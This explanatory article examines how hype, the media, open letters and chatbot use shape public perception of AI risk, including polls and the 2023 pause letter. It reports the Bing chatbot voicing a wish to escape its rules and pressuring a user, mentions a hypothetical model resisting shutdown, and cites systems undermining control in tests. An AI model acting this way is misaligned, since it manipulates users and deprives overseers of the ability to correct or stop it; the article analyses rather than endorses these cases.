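# Hype about AI risk: how chatbots, companies, the media and resignations shape public perception

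## What hype means and why it does not settle whether a warning is true

Since late 2022, many people have come to see artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible threat to humanity. OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six months later, several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some observers take such warnings as honest. Others call them hype and suspect that companies play up the danger of their products to advertise the products' power. The dispute involves two questions, why the warnings spread and whether they are true, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

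### The technology and the danger

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts the strength of the connections between simple processing units whenever the model makes a mistake. People later rate the model's answers, and further training shifts it towards the answers they prefer. A chatbot combines the trained model with a chat window, content filters and other software. Because developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, they cannot always predict what a new model will do or explain why it gave a particular answer. Claims about a model can therefore be exaggerated, but they can also reflect honest uncertainty.

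Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: the death of every human being, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have no say over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. A badly specified goal, harmful human use, or companies competing to deploy systems they do not understand could cause any of the three, even without a conscious or hostile machine.

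In the catastrophic routes that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, an AI system or someone using one starts a hazardous process, the process has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster if people handed over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take them back.

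Much of the argument concerns a middle stage that researchers call loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from August 2026, defines this as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The definition covers both systems that actively undermine control and people who passively give it up. It is unclear how bad the result would be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists outcomes up to extinction, but adds that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and that researchers have described the routes to catastrophe only in broad terms. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas.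 By August, the *Singapore Consensus* cited systems that had used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It treats these cases as evidence about component abilities, which is weaker than evidence that today's systems could cause a full loss of control.

Present harms are the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, misinformation and lost work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI failed and hurt somebody. In Michigan, an algorithm wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment-benefit cases as fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Some critics argue that talk of existential risk draws attention away from people like Russell (the distraction claim).

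### Hype can promise or threaten

Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) gives a strict version for AI, counting any claim about performance or capability as hype if neither reproducible research nor rigorous theory supports it. Other scholars add to the definition. In *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being*, Bareis describes hype as a social process in which opportunists stage an exaggerated future and an excited audience passes it on. He compares the people who start it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. This definition suits a study of marketing, but calling a warning hype in Bareis's sense also accuses the speaker of opportunism, while the 2024 definition implies nothing about motive.

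Hype can also be optimistic or pessimistic. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) describes AI hype as awe and dread at the same time, both based on the assumption that the effect will be huge.

A good example of threatening hype predates ChatGPT by nearly a decade. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, traces it to September 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University ran 702 occupations through an algorithm and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. They assumed that expected applications, such as self-driving cars, would arrive. A later headline, "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034", turned the risk into a certainty and extended it from American jobs to all jobs. Banks and consultancies followed with larger numbers. A 2014 Pew Research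 Center survey of experts, which suggested that new jobs would balance the losses, got almost no coverage. In 2018 the OECD put the share of American jobs at risk at 9%, with another 32% facing large changes. In Audétat's account, the frightening version still attracted investment and pushed governments to write AI strategies. The exaggeration didn't require anyone to lie, since some of it lay in the study's assumptions and much of the rest came in the retelling.

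Critics of a technology can also spread hype, by accepting inflated claims about it and presenting them as dangers. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this criti-hype in a 2021 blog post, and Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the term to talk of an AI apocalypse. Raji and colleagues retell Vinsel's example of researchers who studied online disinformation. The researchers accepted the advertising industry's claim that its algorithms could steer what people buy and how they vote, and warned the public about this power. In fact, the algorithms had little influence on either. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy notorious for psychological profiling of voters, assigned personality scores that were "barely better than chance".

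Laws written on this basis can fail to address the actual harm. In 2021 the American senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) objects that the science does not support reading emotions from faces in this way. A ban limited to protests would leave employers free to use the same software on job applicants, and it would officially support the makers' claim that the software works. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel extended the complaint to his own field in 2024, arguing that critical scholars keep studying hyped, barely used technologies and neglect those that hurt people now.

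A warning can be dismissed as criti-hype only while the capability it describes does not exist, and that can change. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature", because a system has to work at all before it can work too well. They had good grounds, given how many deployed products failed. But by the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems passed licensing exams in law and medicine and wrote functional software from simple prompts, so anyone who makes the 2022 claim now needs current evidence for it.

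### How promises raise money before a technology works

A branch of sociology studies how claims about the future affect the present. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose looking "at" the future instead of "into" it, which means studying how other people's forecasts attract resources and coordinate work, without making forecasts of one's own. Their case was xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human surgery. It promised a convenient supply of organs, but doctors still feared that human bodies would reject tissue too unlike their own and that animal diseases would spread to people because the species were too alike. Surgeons, firms and regulators had to decide what to back before anyone knew whether these fears were justified. Nerlich (2017) explains that the field calls expectations "performative" because a picture of the future prompts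 actions now, such as investments, that help to bring it about.

The sociologist Harro van Lente described the mechanism as a promise-requirement cycle. As Audétat explains it, a promise first gives a project credibility, which brings it money and some years of protection. The researchers must then show a result, which can fall well short of the original promise as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round. Press attention helps at each stage. Audétat cites Ulrike Felt's comparison of how newspapers in four countries covered high-temperature superconductivity in the late 1980s. American papers promoted grand visions of future technology, while the Swiss, German and Austrian press speculated far less about applications. Physicists short of money could use the coverage to bargain with funding agencies.

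Audétat thinks investors and officials find a story compelling because it is popular, whether people greet it with enthusiasm or alarm. A warning about a technology that does not yet exist can therefore attract money and allies much as a promise does. This is a serious reason to look at who gains from warnings about AI, but it does not show whether the technology will arrive. Audétat thinks most ventures that depend on promises never reach the market, but some do, and people cannot tell from the promises which ones will.

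Two terms from the study of news describe what happens once journalists take up a claim. Framing is presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out more than others. For example, one story about a chatbot might focus on cheating at school and another on machines escaping control. Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important, whatever their opinions on those issues.

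### Motive and truth

A speaker's motive matters when people have to take the speaker's word for something, but not when they can check the argument themselves. Suppose an executive whose company is about to sell shares puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and gives no reasons. Listeners can rely only on the executive's competence and honesty, and the share sale is a good reason for caution. If the same executive publishes a test in which a model resisted being switched off, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat it, they can find out whether the result holds regardless of the share sale.

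Probability theory makes the point about testimony exact:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A warning from a speaker who is three times as likely to give it when the danger is real as when it isn't moves the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A warning from a speaker who would give it in either case, because warnings sell, leaves the listener at 10%. Exposing that motive therefore removes a reason to believe in the danger without providing evidence against it. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from people who would lose money if the public became afraid.

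In practice, it is harder to separate a company's argument from its word, because outsiders often cannot check its claims. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep much of what they know about their systems proprietary. A company that publishes one alarming or comforting test may also have run others that it didn't publish. Motives therefore matter, because they affect which results become public. Giving outsiders access to this information would help more than guessing at a company's intentions.

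*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an opinion piece for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, shows how easily the two kinds of objection get mixed. Jones was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic with a warning of human extinction. He makes a fair objection to the argument, that Coxon offered no evidence, but he also questions motives, asking whether a stock-market flotation is behind each new catastrophe. Jones calls this criti-hype, though he means companies' exaggerated criticism of themselves, whereas Vinsel's example was of outside critics. Yet he also says that the existential threat is "very real", and names rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure. Even if he is right about the industry's motives, by his own account there is still a danger to assess.

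The opposite mistake is to trust a claim because the speaker plainly means it. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane told a Cambridge society that pregnancy outside the body would be possible by 1950. He was not raising money for the idea, but he was wrong. When H. G. Wells was asked in 1924 how soon the new atomic science would yield anything practical, he answered that it might take centuries. The atomic bomb took 21 years. His 1914 novel, *The World Set Free*, had come much closer, describing a mid-century war that ended after the use of atomic bombs. Audétat, who recounts both cases, adds that the physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1933 and that it encouraged him in his work. When people resign in order to speak, as Geoffrey Hinton did at Google and Coxon at Anthropic, they give good evidence that they believe what they say, but their reasons still need checking.

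### Warnings before ChatGPT

Public alarm about AI and complaints about hype both predate 2023. Bareis notes that AI experts were telling bold stories about thinking machines as early as the 1950s. By 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both said publicly that superhuman AI could bring enormous benefits or end the human race. Both sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on existential risks, and in January 2015 they joined more than 150 signatories of its open letter on AI, the first well-known letter of its kind. In mild terms, the signatories said they expected great benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and asked for research on avoiding pitfalls. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligent machines as a serious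 existential risk and people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who already thought one-sided media attention to the risks was giving the field a bad name.

The main public events from ChatGPT's release to December 2026 are these:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **February 2023:** *The New York Times* publishes Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot.
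- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter, which asks for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4.
- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- **September 2023:** Ursula von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement in the European Parliament.
- **January 2025:** The first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
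- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement against building superintelligence.
- **February 2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic.

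## What people learned about AI from using chatbots

Before November 2022, few people outside the field had knowingly talked to an AI system that could discuss almost any subject. ChatGPT let them do so for free, and many formed their impression of AI by using it. Polls provide little evidence that this experience frightened them. Frequent users are more hopeful about AI than other people, although the public as a whole has become more pessimistic as use has spread.

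### From a fluent answer to a belief about AI

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a dispute with a landlord and gets a clear reply. People who write well about tenancy law have usually studied it, so the user assumes the chatbot understands the subject. The user then expects it to be just as competent at other tasks, perhaps answering medical questions or making plans. Both assumptions are reasonable with people but risky with a language model, which can explain one thing very well and fail at another that a person would find no harder.

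*The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which users treated fluent output as evidence of understanding even when the system's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise. In other studies it reviews, people attributed beliefs and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. They did so most consistently when a system used language and responded to what they had just said. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, cite earlier work in which people credited a model with more mental abilities after reading as few as three of its answers.

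Their own experiment examined how such impressions relate to people's reliance on ChatGPT. They asked 410 Americans questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population, then showed them an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT. When it contradicted their own, participants switched 58% of the time. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. It was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants' first answers, so switching left their accuracy almost unchanged. Participants who rated ChatGPT highly on abilities such as reasoning and memory followed the advice more often, while those who credited it with feelings followed it slightly less. People seem to judge a chatbot's intelligence separately from its inner life, and to rely on it because they think it is intelligent. Since nobody was shown the same advice attributed to a person,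 the experiment can't show how much of the switching was due to ChatGPT's reputation.

### From ELIZA to LaMDA

People inferred understanding from fluency long before ChatGPT. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed and turning the user's sentence back into a question. If a user typed that they were unhappy, ELIZA might ask how long they had been unhappy, though the program contained nothing about unhappiness beyond the rule for rearranging the sentence. Users still readily attributed understanding to it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, notes that Weizenbaum called this "powerful delusional thinking".

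ELIZA showed that feeling understood by a program is poor evidence that it understands anything. Later programs may understand more, because they can do a great deal that ELIZA couldn't, but the evidence has to come from what they can do.

By 2022, people who built such systems were drawing similar conclusions. In February, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, tweeted that today's large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". That June, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that he believed LaMDA, a conversational system the company was developing, was sentient. According to *Personality testing of large language models*, he claimed it could perceive and express thoughts and feelings, such as worry, as a human child can. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, which also covers chatbots, traces his belief to LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions,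 morality and self-awareness. Lemoine argued that the system needed legal protection. Google and the scientific community rejected his claim, and Google later dismissed him.

LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about feelings. It could have produced more such writing whether or not it felt anything, so its words couldn't show whether it did. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* treats Lemoine's claim as part of a wider problem, which is that researchers and journalists habitually describe language models in terms meant for people. Some critics at the time also complained that the affair drew attention away from more pressing AI risks, an early version of the distraction claim.

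### ChatGPT's release and the Bing conversation

Most of Lemoine's audience couldn't try the system he described, but five months later anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT. It gained a million users within days, according to Pedersen, and 100 million within two months, according to Bareis. In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, 30% of participants in a January 2023 study reported exposure to tools like ChatGPT, compared with 73% in the next study, in April. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI specialist, has said that the new chatbots' abilities helped change his mind about the danger.

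The Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of American adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% by the following summer and 48% by February 2026. When Pew asked in 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, so many people are now largely judging chatbots when they give an opinion about AI.

In February 2023, however, a chatbot conversation that very few people could have had themselves became widely known. Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and was testing it with a limited group of users. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free of its rules,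 and described hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Later it declared its love for Roose and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. The newspaper published his account with the full transcript, and news organisations around the world picked up the story. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, and within days the company capped conversations at five turns.

Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the system hard, and few people would ask a search engine about its shadow self, as he did. Human writing contains many stories about machines that want to be free, so a model trained on it has plenty of material for continuing such a conversation. The transcript is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot wanted anything, but much better evidence that Microsoft didn't know how its product would behave in a long conversation when it gave outsiders access. We also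 can't tell from a single transcript how often such things happened, and the many uneventful Bing chats made no headlines. Bareis studied company websites, statements by technology leaders and *New York Times* coverage, and identified fascination with chatbots' uncanny and manipulative side as one of the four building blocks of the hype around them.

### How many people see a mind in a chatbot

In the best-known study of this question, published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 American adults in 2023. Two-thirds thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. In the University of Waterloo's announcement, Colombatto said the results showed that "a conversation alone" can make people think an agent very different from us has a mind. But the survey compared people who already differed in how much they used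 ChatGPT, and those inclined to see a mind in it may use it more because they enjoy talking to it. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports the researchers' caveat that ordinary people don't understand consciousness the way neuroscientists or psychologists do.

The two-thirds figure also makes people's belief that ChatGPT is conscious seem stronger than it is. When Colombatto and Fleming asked the question again in mid-2024, working with Jonathan Birch on the study with the population quiz, participants answered on a scale from 1 (ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does). Some 57% chose a number above 1, down from 67% in the earlier survey, but the median answer was 6. Most people were allowing for a small possibility. Even Peters, who is careful about what such answers mean, writes that a majority of participants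 "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious", but an answer of 6 out of 100 is much weaker than that.

Other ways of asking produce lower figures. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17% of Americans think some current AI is sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

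People can also call a chatbot conscious without believing it. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that might explain such statements, from pretence to delusion. Some users play along because it makes the conversation more fun, as they might with a cartoon character. Others give the survey answer they think is expected, or decide to treat the system as conscious in case it is. Companies can benefit from the ambiguity. The makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, market it as an "empathetic friend" but say on a help page that it is not sentient.

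It is unclear whether using chatbots more makes people more likely to see a mind in them. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), Replika users gave their chatbot an average personhood rating of 3.53, against 2.30 among ChatGPT users, but people who want a companion may be more inclined to see a chatbot as a person from the start. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the same questions, asked in late 2024, from a nationally representative sample and from people recruited through Prolific, a website widely used for academic studies. The Prolific group had much more experience of AI (64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% of the national sample), but fewer of them believed that sentient AI already existed (11%, against 17%). The groups also differed in education and politics, so experience may not explain the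 gap. The gap is still a reason for caution about studies that recruit through Prolific, including the one with the population quiz.

The Sentience Institute found that more Americans saw emotions and feelings in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the figure had fallen back to its 2021 level, even though use had grown enormously. If talking to chatbots reliably persuaded people that chatbots have feelings, the figure should have kept rising. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or people became familiar with the systems' mistakes.

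Some behaviours can still persuade people that a chatbot is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious, although the same cue could put some respondents off. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs surveys across more than 70 countries, reports in *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* that 36% of respondents had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That figure combines two quite different experiences, and feeling understood by an AI is much less remarkable than feeling that it is conscious.

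Seeing a mind in AI could well make someone more afraid of it. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. But belief in AI minds can't explain much of the growth in public worry. The Sentience Institute found that Americans were significantly more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021, while the share who thought some AI was sentient hardly changed.

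### Whether using chatbots breeds fear

Regular AI users were more optimistic about AI than American adults overall in a June 2025 poll of 1,112 people (YouGov, 2025), the opposite of what we would expect if using AI made people afraid of it. Among people who used AI tools at least weekly, 51% expected AI to affect society positively and 27% negatively. Among all adults, including the weekly users, the figures were 26% and 47%. Excluding the weekly users, who made up 32% of the sample, widens the gap. About 14% of the remaining adults expected a positive effect and 56% a negative one.

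The poll results are consistent with AI use reassuring people, but they fit equally well with nobody having changed their mind. Out of every 100 adults, about 16 were weekly users who expected a positive effect, and about 9 were weekly users who expected a negative one. The same numbers would appear if everyone's opinion were fixed in advance, and roughly three-fifths of the optimists but fewer than a fifth of the pessimists chose to use AI every week. Age, income or type of job could also affect both use and opinion. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give chatbots to a randomly chosen group, or at least follow the same people before and after they started using them.

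Some evidence suggests that people do select themselves this way. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for Pew and asked those who never used chatbots why. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. The doubts about AI that kept these people away from chatbots can't have come from using them.

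Use of AI and pessimism about it have risen together. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 American adults, 27% said they had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Similarly, in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Gallup's 39% is lower than Quinnipiac's 55% partly because Gallup's respondents could say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did.

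These trends are consistent with the YouGov poll. Regular users can be more hopeful than other people in any given year even as both groups become gloomier, for instance because of news about jobs. Recent users may also be less enthusiastic than early ones, especially if their employers expect them to use AI. Young adults are the clearest example of people who use AI heavily but have a low opinion of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. In Gallup's polls, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

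Familiarity can also make people both more excited and more worried. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 44% of the first group were also at least somewhat excited, compared with 12% of the second.

Some worries about AI probably do come from using it, but they tend to be about everyday life. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 39% of users of large language models thought they were becoming too dependent on them for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most people were still generally positive about their own use, but 69% of adults in the same survey said AI would weaken bonds between people. Someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still dread its effect on everyone else, and we can't infer much from either feeling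 about whether they fear human extinction.

### What casual use hides

What people learn about AI also depends on which AI they use and what they use it for. Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to look things up, and 38% of employed adults use them at work. A quarter or fewer use them for other purposes such as entertainment, images or medical advice. Many people only read the AI summaries above their search results. Estimates of how many people use AI also vary. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly, while Rainie and Anderson found in May that 65% had used a large language model in the past week.

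Free chatbots can lag well behind the strongest models. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, while free users stayed on the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. The pause letter, published that month, called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. People who had used only the free ChatGPT had never tried GPT-4 and could easily have found the signatories' alarm absurd.

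Today the larger difference is often between chatbots and agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as searching files, writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes sees none of this, and may underestimate how useful agents are and how much damage they could do. But casual use can also make AI look better than it is. A chatbot may give an eloquent answer to one legal question and then cite a nonexistent case in the next, and a user who doesn't know the subject may never find out.

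## Open letters warning of AI, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, while the public was trying out free chatbots, more than a thousand technologists and researchers signed an open letter asking for a halt to work on stronger systems. Two more open letters followed by October 2025. All three show that many experts were willing to sign a public warning about AI. They are weaker evidence of what those experts believed, because people often sign a letter without agreeing with all of it.

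### How signatures become news

The organisers of an open letter write a short text and ask well-known people to sign it. Journalists cover the letter because of who signed, and readers easily take the list to mean that experts agree with the text. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign. Fortune (2023) opened its report with Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, then mentioned the total of more than 1,100 signatories.

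An open letter's list of signatures is a poor measure of agreement. Someone who accepts every line looks the same on it as someone who only likes the general idea. The list also leaves out everyone who declined to sign and everyone the organisers never asked. A thousand signatures could come from a field where nearly everyone is worried or from one where few people are, and finding out which would take a survey of the whole field.

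### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public on 28 March. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on every major developer. If the companies didn't act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. Other AI research could continue. The letter also proposed lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

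The letter argued that labs were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, whether they should build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions extend harms that AI was already causing, while the last two concern existential risk. The letter also cited OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent review and a limit on the growth of computing power, and argued that this point had already come.

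The pause letter left unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, as the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold based on the computation used in a training run, which would have been workable but would have missed a model that improved through better methods. As a precedent, the institute pointed to biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and agreed on rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. But the letter was addressed to companies in fierce competition, each with reason to fear that the others would carry on.

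The first list of signatories contained false names. Pirate Wires reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates had appeared at the top, so Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that the signatures were fake, and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. According to the institute, someone had shared the letter on social media before the organisers were ready, and others had maliciously added names. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some genuine signatories also backed away from their positions. The fake names were especially damaging because the letter depended on its signatories for attention.

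The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 30,000. No leading lab paused. Six months after publication, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop companies from working towards stronger models. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which executives felt unable to pause.

### Why people signed it

In the weeks after the letter came out, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

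Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't agree with the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

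Signatories thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted the letter to make other people notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, saw no other way to attract so much media coverage. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few large companies. Some also feared extinction, and James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

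Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and people from MIT were heavily overrepresented. The letter had also drawn a lot of criticism by the time of the interviews, which may have led some signatories to distance themselves from it. So we can't use the study to estimate how many of the 30,000 feared extinction. (Struckman and Kupiec put the number of signatures at more than 50,000, well above the Future of Life Institute's own count.) But the study does show that several prominent signatories rejected much of the text, and the institute itself acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely. The list of signatures was reasonable evidence that many experts thought companies were moving too fast, but much weaker evidence that they expected AI to threaten humanity's survival.

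### Hype, present harms and Elon Musk

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors (2023) replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" make people imagine a sentient being behind the text, and so trust a chatbot's output too readily and hold the software responsible instead of the company that built it.

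They also argued that the letter was a distraction, because it ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed these omissions to longtermism, an outlook that gives great moral weight to the distant future and that they consider dangerous.

Gebru and colleagues were right to object to the letter's language, since nothing in it established that language models have minds. Their charge of hype is less convincing when applied to the models' abilities. Later systems have largely borne out the letter's claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Gebru and colleagues also went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because it raised propaganda and asked for watermarks and liability for harm caused by AI. But it mostly treated such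 harms as still to come, and it didn't mention exploited workers or stolen data.

Some signatories were concerned about the same people the critics said the letter ignored. Gebru and colleagues, who criticised the letter, named workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Winfield, who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec he was angry that companies outsource content moderation to badly paid workers and give them no psychological support. The disagreement was therefore partly about which dangers to emphasise.

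Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to make existential threats worse. She had argued in her research that AI systems already in use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. If so, present harms and existential risk overlap, and limiting only the strongest new models would leave some of the danger. Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously, and that citing a paper didn't imply that its authors endorsed the letter.

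Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, blames longtermists' earlier hype for helping to create the race that the letter warned about. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres argues that longtermists promoted artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task) as humanity's saviour, that billionaires believed them, and that companies then set out to build it.

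The Future of Life Institute, accused of fuelling hype, answered that no known barrier prevents AI from reaching human level. It admitted it might be wrong, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right.

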